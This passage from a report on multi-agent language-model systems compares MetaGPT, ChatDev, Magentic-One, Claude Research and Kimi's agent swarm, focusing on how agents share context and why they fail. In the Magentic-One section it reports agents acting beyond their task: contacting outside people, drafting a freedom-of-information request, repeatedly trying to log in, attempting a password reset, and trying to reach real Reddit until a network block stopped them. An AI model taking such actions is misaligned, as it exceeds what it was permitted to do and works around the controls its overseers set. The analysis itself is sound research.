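On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, MetaGPT with GPT-4 solved 85.9% at the first attempt. On MBPP, a set of 427 similar problems, it solved 87.7%. Hong and colleagues compared the HumanEval result with the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone, but when they ran GPT-4 themselves, it averaged between 72% and 81%, depending on the prompt and on how they extracted code from its answers. Letting the engineer agent run its code added 4.2 percentage points. Without that feature, MetaGPT would have scored about 81.7%,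 hardly more than GPT-4's best average alone. The division into roles therefore seems to have contributed very little here. This is unsurprising, since each problem requires only one function with a given description, which leaves almost no work to divide.

Whole programs are a better test. Hong and colleagues had people score seven of them, including a snake game and a tool for customer records, from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT's programs averaged 3.75 and ChatDev's 2.25. MetaGPT's programs also needed fewer manual corrections, an average of 0.83 compared with 2.5 for ChatDev's, but MetaGPT used 31,255 tokens per program compared with ChatDev's 19,292.

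Qian and colleagues found the opposite. They used GPT-3.5 for every system and took their tasks from a collection of 1,200 software descriptions. ChatDev's programs ran in 88% of cases, MetaGPT's in 41%, and those of GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system, in 36%. Human judges preferred ChatDev's program to MetaGPT's in 88% of comparisons.

Each system thus beat the other by a wide margin in its own team's test. The choice of model may partly explain these conflicting results. In a trial on five tasks, Hong and colleagues found that MetaGPT's average score for working code fell from 3.8 with GPT-4 to 2.8 with GPT-3.5. Cemri and colleagues, who had built neither system, later tested both on their own programming benchmark. MetaGPT succeeded on 40% of the tasks and ChatDev on 33%. This gap is too small to show whether documents or conversations are the better way to share context.

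### What happened when the builders removed roles

Hong and colleagues also ran MetaGPT with some of its roles missing. The table gives averages over two tasks.

| Roles present | Lines of code | Cost | Manual corrections | Score for working code (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer only | 83 | $0.92 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, product manager | 112 | $1.06 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 143 | $1.20 | 4 | 2.5 |
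| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 205 | $1.25 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | 191 | $1.39 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The engineer did much better with the other roles than without them. Adding a project manager without an architect did not improve the score for working code, perhaps because dividing a program into files helps little if no agent has worked out how the files fit together. The comparison used only two tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

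The experiment is weaker evidence about context than it seems, because every extra role adds both a document for the engineer to read and another round of work on the problem. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would keep all the roles and documents and change only which documents the engineer reads. Hong and colleagues didn't do this, but they did vary the length of the user's request on five tasks. Lengthening it from about 13 words to 42 made the programs 44% longer but raised the score for working code only from 3.8 to 4.0, and the number of manual corrections went up slightly. For something as familiar as a brick-breaking game, the product manager can apparently fill in most of what a short request leaves out.

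In their ablations of ChatDev, Qian and colleagues measured quality as the product of three numbers: the share of programs without unfinished placeholders, the share that run, and a similarity score between the code and the request. The full system scored 0.40. Quality fell to 0.25 when they ended the chain after the first draft of the code, and to 0.31 when they kept the assistants from asking for details. The second drop suggests that missing details mattered, although asking also gives the agents extra rounds to improve the code.

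Removing the role descriptions from all the prompts did the most damage, lowering quality to 0.22 and the share of programs that ran from 88% to 58%. One description told the programmer to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote command-line programs. Another told the reviewer to look carefully for bugs, and without it the reviewer's comments became vague. The agents had lost some of their instructions about what a good result looks like, which are part of goal understanding. A single agent could have used the same instructions, so the drop does not prove that specialisation works.

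Many of the mistakes that ChatDev's roles caught were simple. In the testing phase, 46% of the errors occurred because the program could not find a software module. An agent that can run its own code will see that error without another agent's help. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reports that, across tasks and frameworks, the lead of multi-agent systems over single agents shrank as the underlying models improved, which supports the idea that such help mattered most for weak models. Later systems have largely dropped the job titles, though shared design documents reappeared in coding swarms such as Cursor's.

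### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, conducted the broadest study of how systems of this generation fail. They collected *traces*, complete records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven systems: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Annotators first read more than 150 traces from five of the systems without a fixed list of errors, then grouped the problems they found into 14 failure modes. The April 2025 version of the paper covers more than 200 traces. The dataset has since grown to 1,642 traces, most of them labelled by a language model.

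To check that the definitions were clear, three people labelled the same traces independently. Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. The first attempt, on five traces, gave only 0.24. After the annotators discussed their disagreements and rewrote, merged and split the categories, kappa reached 0.88. That is high, but it comes from 15 traces and from people who had worked out the definitions together. The language model's labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.77. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators who had not designed the scheme used four categories derived from it and reached 0.62 on the main category, by a related measure for more than two people. Their task was somewhat different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is a reason not to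 rely on small differences between modes.

The table lists the shares from the April 2025 version. The last column is an interpretation and not part of the study.

| Failure mode | Share of labels | Would more context help? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps already done | 17.14% | Sometimes |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.98% | Hardly |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 11.65% | Yes |
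| Disobeying the task specification | 10.98% | Hardly |
| Not knowing when to stop | 9.82% | Sometimes |
| Ending too early | 7.82% | Sometimes |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.15% | Sometimes |
| Missing or incomplete checking | 6.82% | Hardly |
| Incorrect checking | 6.66% | Hardly |
| Losing the conversation history | 3.33% | Yes |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.33% | Yes |
| Withholding information | 1.66% | Yes |
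| Disobeying the role specification | 0.50% | Hardly |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 0.17% | Hardly |

Four modes clearly involve missing context: failing to ask, losing the history, restarting the conversation and withholding information. Together they make up 19% of the labels. In the conference example, the venue worker would be withholding information if it knew that the hall had no kitchen and left this out of its handoff. The catering worker would be failing to ask if its brief didn't cover the kitchen and it ordered hot food without checking.

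More context would do little for the modes marked "hardly", which account for 39%. An agent that works out the right action and then takes a different one, or that disobeys a specification in its own prompt, already had the information it needed. Checking is less clear-cut, because a checker could miss a fault through not knowing what the user wanted, but ChatDev's reviewers and testers have the customer's request and can still pass a bad program. More context might or might not help with the remaining 42%. For example, an agent may repeat a step because the record of it has dropped out of its context window, but it may also do so while the record is still there.

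Even 19% is a generous estimate of the failures that call for the big picture, because a single fact would often have been enough, as with the kitchen. *ToMAS* (2026) searched the released traces with coordination failures for cases that depended on what one agent needed to know about another's situation. MetaGPT alone supplied 217 of the coded traces, but the search produced only 39 clean test questions in total. A strict standard for usable questions may partly explain the low number.

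### Why the shares do not measure the need for context

The percentages in the table add up to 100, so they are shares of all the labels, not the proportion of runs in which each failure occurred. If a builder eliminated every repeated step, the share of failures to ask for clarification would rise from 11.65% to about 14%, even though no worker would need more information than before. The shares also depend on which runs the annotators read. An earlier count, still shown in a diagram in the same version, put checking at 31% of the failures, compared with 21% in the table.

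How often each failure occurs also depends on how the agents communicate. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), losing the history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps occur only when the agents share one process, not when each agent holds its own context. Those three modes make up nearly 23% of the labels. If each worker had a separate context window, the same lack of information would have to be labelled as a different failure or appear as a wrong answer. A change in communication can also make a rare failure common. Ignoring another agent's input is at the bottom of the table, but *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies the same scheme to agents that can consult a stronger model, found a lot of it on software repair tasks when the agent did not decide for itself when to consult.

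A label also marks something that went wrong in a run, which may not be what made the run fail. Cemri and colleagues found failure modes in successful runs too. They tried to repair ChatDev by rewriting its role specifications and changing its structure, but considered the 15.6% gain too small to make the system reliable. Those changes did not isolate the effect of the amount of context either.

The more basic difficulty is that a count of failures covers only the systems that people built. ChatDev shows every worker the customer's request, so its traces contain no failures caused by hiding it. The count will therefore make the request look equally unimportant whether it is essential or useless to most of the roles.

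## Magentic-One: an orchestrator that keeps written ledgers

MetaGPT and ChatDev follow an order of work that people set in advance. In Magentic-One, which Microsoft Research released in November 2024, a language model called the orchestrator chooses which worker acts next at every step and records the basis for each choice in written ledgers. Researchers can read the ledgers to see how the orchestrator represents the job, and they can test the system without them.

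*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an orchestrator with four workers. The WebSurfer operates a browser, the FileSurfer opens documents, the Coder writes programs and the ComputerTerminal runs them. The ComputerTerminal contains no language model, and the other agents mostly used GPT-4o. The workers are divided by the kind of tool they use rather than by job title. Fourney and colleagues prefer this because a "researcher" and a "data analyst" would both need a browser, whereas the same WebSurfer can be used for any job that involves the web.

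### Two ledgers and two loops

When a request arrives, the orchestrator fills in a *task ledger*. It contains

- facts that the request states or that the team has verified
- facts to look up
- facts to derive by calculation or reasoning
- educated guesses
- a plan in ordinary language that assigns each step to a worker.

The guesses let the orchestrator use what its model learned in training while marking that knowledge as uncertain. If time runs out, the orchestrator can answer with a guess.

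The orchestrator then starts the inner loop, which assigns the work. In each round it writes a *progress ledger* by answering five questions:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which worker should act next?
- What instruction or question should that worker receive?

The orchestrator sends the instruction, reads the reply and answers the five questions again. Each time it finds that the team is repeating itself or not making progress, it adds one to a counter. When the counter passes two, the orchestrator returns to the outer planning loop. There it considers what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the facts and guesses, and writes a new plan. ReWOO's planner cannot revise its plan in this way. After replanning, all the agents clear their contexts, so the workers start again with only what the orchestrator passes on.

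### One question through both loops

Fourney and colleagues tested the system on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files or calculating, and that have one short answer a program can check. One question requires finding which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east and answering with only the city names, in alphabetical order.

The task ledger might start with the required format as a given fact. The presidents' birthplaces and their coordinates are facts to look up, and the westernmost and easternmost cities are facts to derive. The orchestrator could record Honolulu, where Barack Obama was born, and a town near Boston as guesses. Under the plan, the WebSurfer collects birthplaces and coordinates, the Coder writes a program that sorts them by longitude, and the ComputerTerminal runs it.

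In the first rounds of the inner loop, the WebSurfer finds a list of birthplaces. Suppose the orchestrator next asks for coordinates from a map site that keeps returning an error. After three failed rounds, the counter reaches three and the orchestrator replans. It moves the birthplaces to the verified facts, notes that the map site doesn't work, and has the WebSurfer look for a table of city coordinates instead. This time the program runs, and its output has Honolulu at one end and Quincy, Massachusetts, at the other.

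The orchestrator still has to decide whether the request is fully satisfied. John Adams was born in what was then Braintree and is now Quincy. "Braintree, Honolulu" and "Honolulu, Quincy" therefore name the same two places, but GAIA compares the answer with a single string. Sorting longitudes doesn't require a worker to consider which name to use. The orchestrator has to check the wording of the question, which in this case still leaves some doubt about which name is expected.

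### What the workers see

Fourney and colleagues don't say explicitly what each worker reads, but several details imply that workers see more than the latest instruction. They intend the guesses in the task ledger partly for workers that get stuck, and they describe the plan as a hint that workers need not follow exactly. Both remarks make sense only if workers can read the ledger. The Coder is also meant to analyse information that other workers collected, and Microsoft's published source code runs the team as a group chat managed by the orchestrator. The workers therefore probably see the running conversation, including the ledger, until the orchestrator next replans and clears it.

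Some of them hardly need it. The WebSurfer, for example, turns each request into a single action, such as a click or a search, and reports what the page now looks like. Fourney and colleagues compare this to technical support by phone, where the person giving instructions knows what to do but can't touch the machine.

In Microsoft's newer software for such teams, each worker should see its own instruction and the other workers' replies, but not the other workers' instructions. A bug in one .NET release sent each worker the others' instructions instead of their replies. Such an error is easy to overlook when the orchestrator has all the replies and can repeat what matters in its next instruction.

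The clearest case of missing context occurred on WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. Its tasks refer to a forum as Reddit, although the site runs on different software called Postmill. The agents reported that they were on the wrong website, and some tried to visit the real Reddit until a network block stopped them. Fourney and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt explaining what the site was.

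### Removing the ledgers, and removing workers

To find out what the ledgers contribute, Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chooses which agent acts next. Performance on GAIA's 165 validation questions fell by 31%. This was roughly as much as it fell when they removed individual workers, which lowered it by between 21% (for the Coder and the code executor) and 39% (for the FileSurfer). These drops must be relative, because the GPT-4o version answered only 32.3% of GAIA's test questions correctly and so could not have lost 39 percentage points.

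But the experiment removed much more than written notes. The simpler orchestrator also made no plan, didn't check for loops and gave no explicit instructions, so the workers had to infer from the conversation what to do. The result is decent evidence that a team sharing a conversation does better when one agent manages the job, but we can't tell how much of the 31% comes from having a written record.

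Removing a worker did not always stop the system from doing that worker's job. Without the Coder and the ComputerTerminal, the remaining agents solved one task by having the FileSurfer read a program and predict its output. Without the FileSurfer, the remaining agents looked for a website that could display a PDF. The orchestrator could look for another way because it had the goal as well as the next step.

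### Errors that a ledger did not prevent

Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o read the logs, write a post-mortem for each task and group the problems under labels. The most common problem was persisting with actions that weren't working, such as repeating a failed search without changing the query. The second most common was accepting results without enough checking. Clumsy navigation of websites and failure to use available tools were also common.

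Poor communication between agents ranked lower. In some examples, instructions were so vague that work had to restart. In others, the WebSurfer and FileSurfer did not pass on what they found, so the orchestrator had to decide with incomplete information. Unlike Cemri and colleagues, Fourney and colleagues do not report comparing the labels with human judgments, so the ranking deserves only modest trust. However, the Berkeley study also found that repetition was the most frequent failure.

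Repetition is a surprising failure because the orchestrator checks in every round whether the team is repeating itself. Evidently a model can have a record of its failures and still judge it badly. The orchestrator's checking of answers has the same weakness. *Team-One*, Microsoft's documentation of an earlier version, describes a run on a question about how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon. A worker correctly calculates about 17,130 hours, which makes the answer 17, but then reports "17,000 thousand hours", and the orchestrator confirms it. The error may be in the description rather than the run, but if the run did end this way, the orchestrator approved an answer a thousand times too large even though it had the question.

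Better reasoning in the orchestrator might help more than a fuller ledger. When Fourney and colleagues used OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview for the outer loop and the Coder, the GAIA test score rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. But each score has a margin of error of more than five points either way, and the researchers changed two components at once.

### A memory that only the orchestrator reads

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Its orchestrator has three workers, for web search, code and files. Each worker receives a short task description and produces a single response. The orchestrator and workers all write to a shared memory with four parts: an analysis of the question, the steps so far, the results from tools, and the sub-goals. Only the orchestrator reads this memory. Before each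 step, the orchestrator gets the original question and a compact summary of the memory instead of the full conversation. These workers see less than Magentic-One's do.

Żywot and colleagues used open models from the Qwen3 family, mainly one with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, a rough measure of size). Qwen3 models can "think", meaning write out their reasoning before answering, and the experimenters switched this on or off separately for the orchestrator and the workers. Every figure in the table is the percentage of correct answers with the 8-billion-parameter model. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several documents, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

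| Set-up | GAIA | MuSiQue | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, no thinking | 12.7 | 11.0 | 42.4 | 20.0 |
| Team, only workers think | 15.8 | 14.0 | 41.9 | 25.0 |
| Team, only orchestrator thinks | 23.0 | 14.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 |
| Team, all think | 24.8 | 15.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 |
| One agent with tools, no thinking | 15.2 | 10.5 | 39.9 | 20.0 |
| One agent with tools, thinking | 21.8 | 13.0 | 45.5 | 40.0 |

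On GAIA, thinking in the orchestrator produced 17 more right answers out of 165, and thinking in the workers produced five more. Averaged over all the benchmarks, thinking in the orchestrator added only 0.6 seconds per question, because the orchestrator called workers less than half as often, while thinking in the workers added 6.1 seconds. In one example, an orchestrator without thinking called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it found the line of dialogue it needed in a single web search.

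The largest gains have little to do with managing workers, though. On AIME, the thinking orchestrator solved the problems itself without calling any workers, and on GPQA the number of calls fell from 72 to five. MuSiQue is a better test of delegation because the system kept searching the web in every set-up, and there thinking helped equally wherever it took place. Thinking also greatly improved a single agent's results on GAIA. The thinking team beat that agent by just two questions and tied with a single agent four times its size.

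The results for small workers are more useful for the weak claim about decomposition. With a thinking orchestrator, workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters led to GAIA scores of 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6%. When the orchestrator did not think, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. A very small worker with a short task description was good enough when the orchestrator planned well, perhaps partly because the orchestrator then relied on its workers less. Żywot and colleagues conclude that planning limits such teams more than execution does. But making a thinking orchestrator bigger brought only moderate gains, smaller than those from letting the 8-billion-parameter orchestrator think. When all agents could think, a 32-billion-parameter orchestrator scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, no better than the 8-billion-parameter one. AOrchestra, a later case, also tests a weaker orchestrator.

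Another test removed the shared memory but kept the orchestrator's thinking. Scores fell only from 23.0% to 21.8% on GAIA and rose from 14.0% to 18.0% on MuSiQue. On AIME they dropped from 55.0% to 36.7%. If the orchestrator never called any workers on AIME, lost worker reports cannot explain that drop, and losing the initial analysis of the question is a likelier explanation. A structured record therefore made little difference on the tasks that workers shared. Most of these tasks took only a few steps, and a record should matter more in longer ones.

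### How much of the goal is in the ledgers

Both systems give one agent the original request and a record of progress. Neither experiment tested the system without the request, so the results can't show whether a system could work without any agent that holds the goal, as the strong claim requires. They do show how little the goal has to contain for tasks of this kind. Most entries in the task ledger are task context: what the team has found, what is missing and who should do what. The orchestrator needs to understand the goal mainly to judge whether the request is fully satisfied, because it must know what would count as success.

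A GAIA question about presidents' birthplaces specifies what counts as a correct answer, so the orchestrator doesn't need to know why someone is asking. Fourney and colleagues also describe a more open request to survey the past month's papers on AI safety and make a short slide presentation. The orchestrator can verify that the slides exist and cover the papers, but the ledger contains nothing about whether the audience is a research group or a company's board unless the user has mentioned it. A presentation that suits one may be useless to the other.

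*Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), from Microsoft, announced that Magentic-One's design is now a stable part of the company's developer tools. Microsoft's documentation describes an option that lets a person approve the plan or send it back with comments before work begins. A user could then add the missing audience, but that understanding would come from the user. The documentation also cautions that nobody has tested how well the design works with workers other than the original ones.

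The orchestrator records the state of the job and takes into account what each worker can do. Neither ledger covers matters of strategic awareness, such as what other people want, what the system could gain by controlling an account, or what would happen if someone switched it off.

Even so, the agents sometimes made plans that involved people and institutions outside the task. A few times they sought human help by posting on social media or emailing textbook authors, and once they drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. When a faulty set-up kept them out of a test website, they kept trying to log in until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. They failed each time because they lacked the tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them. Seeking help from a textbook author is far from modelling what power would make possible. But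 the idea that a public body might release a document on request must have come from the model's training, so the plans drew on knowledge of the wider world that the ledger left out.

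## Research agents: Claude Research and Kimi's agent swarm

Magentic-One's orchestrator uses one worker at a time, so each worker can build on what the previous ones found. Many research jobs don't need this. If someone wants the names of the directors of fifty companies, fifty workers can each look up one company at the same time, because finding Apple's directors doesn't depend on knowing Microsoft's. Working in parallel saves time, but workers can't learn from each other while working, so more depends on the brief each one gets.

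Anthropic added an orchestrator-worker system called Research to its assistant Claude in 2025. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released an "agent swarm" with its model Kimi K2.5 in early 2026. Anthropic used written prompts to get its orchestrator to delegate well, while Moonshot trained its orchestrator to do so.

### One question through Claude Research

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes each stage of the process. Suppose a user asks what caused the semiconductor shortage and whether another one is likely. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window. The system cuts off text once the window exceeds 200,000 tokens, so the plan could otherwise be cut off during a long job while the orchestrator still needed it.

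The orchestrator then decides how many workers to create. Early versions sometimes created 50 for a simple question, so Anthropic put rules of thumb in the prompt. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison takes two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may take more than ten workers.

Each worker gets a brief with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. For the semiconductor question, one worker's brief might be to find out why carmakers ran out of chips in 2021. It could suggest company reports and the trade press as sources, specify a dated list of causes as the output, and exclude present-day supply chains. The worker searches, evaluates the results, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query. When it has enough, it sends its findings back as a handoff.

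The orchestrator waits for the whole group of workers to finish, combines their handoffs and decides whether to continue. If two handoffs conflict on how much a factory fire mattered, the orchestrator can create another worker to investigate the fire, or change its strategy. Once the orchestrator stops, a separate agent searches the documents for the passage that supports each claim in the report, so the user receives an answer with citations.

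So the orchestrator has the user's question, the plan and the findings, but not most of the pages that the workers read. Anthropic also recommends that workers save long outputs, such as code or data, as files and give the orchestrator only a reference. The orchestrator then reads even less, and details aren't lost in its retelling.

### What the workers know

At first, Anthropic let the orchestrator write short briefs, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a worker explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others investigated the same 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that without detailed briefs, workers duplicated each other's searches, left gaps or failed to find what they needed.

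Giving these workers the user's full question would not have prevented the duplication, because two workers that both knew it could still have picked the supply chains of 2025. They lacked task context about what the other workers were doing. The orchestrator can supply this in advance with a one-sentence boundary in the brief, because it divided the job. Like the missing sentence about the kitchen, the failure is little evidence against the weak claim, but it does suggest that whoever writes the briefs has to consider all the tasks together.

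Workers can also receive too much information. In early versions, agents distracted each other with excessive updates. In the system Anthropic released, workers can't coordinate with each other, and the orchestrator can't redirect them once they have started. Anthropic considers this a bottleneck and expects that letting agents communicate during the work will eventually be worth the added complexity. It reports all this from experience and doesn't measure how often workers duplicated searches or how much the longer briefs helped.

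Anthropic's list of what a brief should contain does not include the user's question. Simon Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes a passage from the example prompts the company published for the system, which instructs the orchestrator to start several workers at once, typically three, and to leave long series of tool calls to them. Another passage instructs a worker to keep checking what it still has to gather "to accomplish the task". A worker could do this whether it had the user's question or only its own part, so these passages don't settle how much workers understand of the user's goal. Their understanding may vary from job to job because the orchestrator writes each brief.

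Agents get some information about the goal from standing instructions instead. Human testers noticed that early versions tended to choose content farms, websites that mass-produce pages to rank high in search results, over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic added advice to the prompts on how to judge sources, which helped. An agent with this advice has some guidance on what makes a research report good, even if nobody has told it who wants this particular report or why.

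### Better division or more computation?

On one of Anthropic's internal research tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. This is presumably a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40%, the team would have scored about 76%. Anthropic doesn't report either score or the number of questions. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the search among its workers, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches.

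The workers ran on a cheaper model than the single agent did, so the gain can't come from better workers, but it could easily come from more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. These are typical figures, not measurements from the test. With more tokens, a system can run more searches, read more pages and check more of what it finds, which could improve its report even if dividing the work contributed nothing.

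Anthropic's analysis of performance on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find information, supports this explanation. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

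The 80% figure describes a statistical association and comes from a different test than the 90.2% gain, so it doesn't show that tokens account for 80% of that gain. Tokens also vary in usefulness. Anthropic found that switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger performance gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

On this explanation, dividing the work still matters because ten workers have ten context windows and can therefore read more than a single agent with one. But another way of making room for more reading might help just as much. Testing this would require giving the single agent the same total budget and some way to continue after its window fills up. In the multi-hop reasoning comparison described earlier, a single agent with an equal budget did better than a team, and other researchers have since run more comparisons with matched computation.

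Which explanation is right matters little for the weak claim, because workers with limited briefs did useful research either way. The rival explanation matters more to anyone who hopes that dividing a problem makes it easier to understand, because the 90.2% figure doesn't clearly support that idea.

Anthropic also says the design works badly for jobs in which all agents have to share the same context, and for jobs with many dependencies between agents, which this report calls tightly coupled tasks. Its example is programming, where most jobs have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does. In 2025 it also thought agents were not yet good at coordinating and delegating in real time. In the same week, Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, published advice against building teams of agents. The two companies had different work in mind, so their advice conflicts less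 than it seems to. The design also uses 15 times the tokens of a chat, so a task has to be valuable enough to justify the cost.

### Kimi's swarm: training only the orchestrator

Anthropic improved its orchestrator by watching it fail and rewriting its prompt. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) instead describes a way to train an orchestrator with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely.

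The orchestrator has two tools in addition to ordinary ones such as web search. With `create_subagent`, it creates a worker with a name and standing instructions about its role and limits. With `assign_task`, it sends a brief to a worker, which returns a single message when it is done. No one specifies the roles beforehand, so the orchestrator can create a fact-checker for one question and a file downloader for another. The workers all run on versions of Kimi K2.5 and differ mainly in their instructions.

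During training, Moonshot updates only the orchestrator and keeps the workers frozen, because the final answer doesn't show which agent did its part well. A wrong answer may result from the orchestrator dividing the question badly or from a worker misreading a page, and a correct answer may come despite a worker's mistake. If all the agents learned from the same final result, some would be rewarded for mistakes or penalized for good work, and each would have to adapt to others that kept changing. With frozen workers, the orchestrator can treat their handoffs like search results, as information from a source that it can use but not change. To save computation, Moonshot started training with small models as workers and later replaced them with larger ones.

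The reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance part measures how good the final answer is. The parallel part rewards the orchestrator for creating workers. Without this reward, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, a problem the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. But the orchestrator can also collect the reward by creating dozens of workers without dividing the task sensibly. The finish part discourages this by rewarding the share of assigned tasks that workers complete.

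An orchestrator could still earn both extra rewards by handing out trivial tasks that any worker can finish. Moonshot removes this incentive by gradually reducing λ₁ and λ₂ to zero. By the end of training, the reward depends only on the quality of the result, so creating workers helps only if they contribute to it.

Moonshot also limits how long a job may take, using a measure called *critical steps*. A job consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator takes a step, which may start a group of workers, and the stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes:

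critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

For example, the orchestrator takes one step to start three workers, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 steps in total. If the orchestrator splits the longest task into two tasks of 15 steps, the stage counts as only 16 critical steps, with the same total. Adding five more workers with tasks of 10 steps each does not change the critical-step count, even though the system does 50 more steps of work. The measure therefore favors an even division of work and does not penalize a larger total.

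The training questions call for searching many sources at once, following several lines of reasoning, or working through many documents and files. None includes an instruction for the orchestrator to use workers, but an agent working alone would usually run out of steps.

### What Kimi's workers receive

One published example shows how unevenly understanding can be distributed among agents. A user provides 32 recordings of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, 24 hours in all, and asks for a web page with a timeline of events and the moments when the player reaches a new level. The orchestrator creates 32 workers and gives each a recording to analyse and a file for the results. It then reads the files, picks the most dramatic moments and creates nine more workers to cut short clips.

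The brief for one of these clips gives the name of the recording, the start and end times, the place to save the result and the exact command to run. It describes the clip as the start of a battle and leaves out the web page, though the folder has "web" in its name. The worker begins its reasoning with "The user wants me to extract a 10-second video clip", as if the clip were the whole job, and later summarises its result for the "main agent". It needs so little context because the orchestrator has already chosen these ten seconds out of 24 hours, which was the decision that required an overview.

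The Kimi Team presents this isolation as an advantage because it keeps the orchestrator's context window clear. But the team did not run the swarm with better-informed workers, so we can't tell whether giving them a sentence about the web page would have led to better clips.

Kimi's training also bears on Ngo's prediction that learned structures would outperform modules with roles specified by humans. Moonshot's orchestrator learned how to divide work, with no fixed roles, because doing so increased its reward. But the outcome is less opaque than Ngo feared, because the orchestrator still writes its briefs in ordinary language, so a person can read what each of the 32 workers was supposed to do.

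### How much the swarm gained

The Kimi Team compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three tests. WideSearch requires collecting large sets of facts. Its F1 score combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of required items that the system found. The third test, Moonshot's own, includes tasks such as reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

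| Test | Single agent | Single agent that clears its history | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

A single agent achieved most of the swarm's 17.8-percentage-point gain on BrowseComp without any division of work. In the basic set-up, a single agent that ran out of context failed the question. When Moonshot let the agent discard its history and carry on (the middle column), its score rose by 14.3 points, about four-fifths of the swarm's gain. Anthropic's comparison lacked this kind of control. The result suggests that on this test the swarm mostly helped by getting around the context limit.

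The swarm kept a 3.5-point lead over the history-clearing agent on BrowseComp, but it could also use more computation. Moonshot allowed the orchestrator 15 steps and each worker up to 100, so ten workers could make 1,000 tool calls in total. The Kimi Team stresses that the swarm won with far fewer critical steps, which is a real advantage for a user waiting for an answer. But critical steps are a misleading measure of computation, because ten workers taking 100 steps each count the same as one worker taking 100. The lead also comes from a single run, whereas the WideSearch scores are averages of four.

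The savings in time are more convincing. On WideSearch, a single agent took about three times as long as the swarm to reach an F1 score of 30%, and 4.5 times as long to reach 70%. Such savings are to be expected, because loosely coupled searches can run side by side. Moonshot's own test also shows a large gain, but the company designed its tasks to reward parallel work, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

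The training results may be more interesting for decomposition. Accuracy on the training tasks rose while the workers remained frozen, so the improvement must have come from the orchestrator. This fits Żywot and colleagues' finding that better reasoning helped more in the orchestrator than in the workers. However, Moonshot's orchestrator can also search and answer questions itself, and the Kimi Team doesn't separate the effect of better delegation from that of better solo work.

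Moonshot has since made the swarm larger. Kimi's website gives a maximum of 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, can use 300 workers and 4,000 steps, and it reassigns a task when a worker fails or gets stuck. Anthropic has kept the basic design too. In Claude Science, a research tool it released in 2026, a coordinating agent creates specialist workers, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations before the user sees the results, according to R&D World.

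### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger search, in biology. According to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

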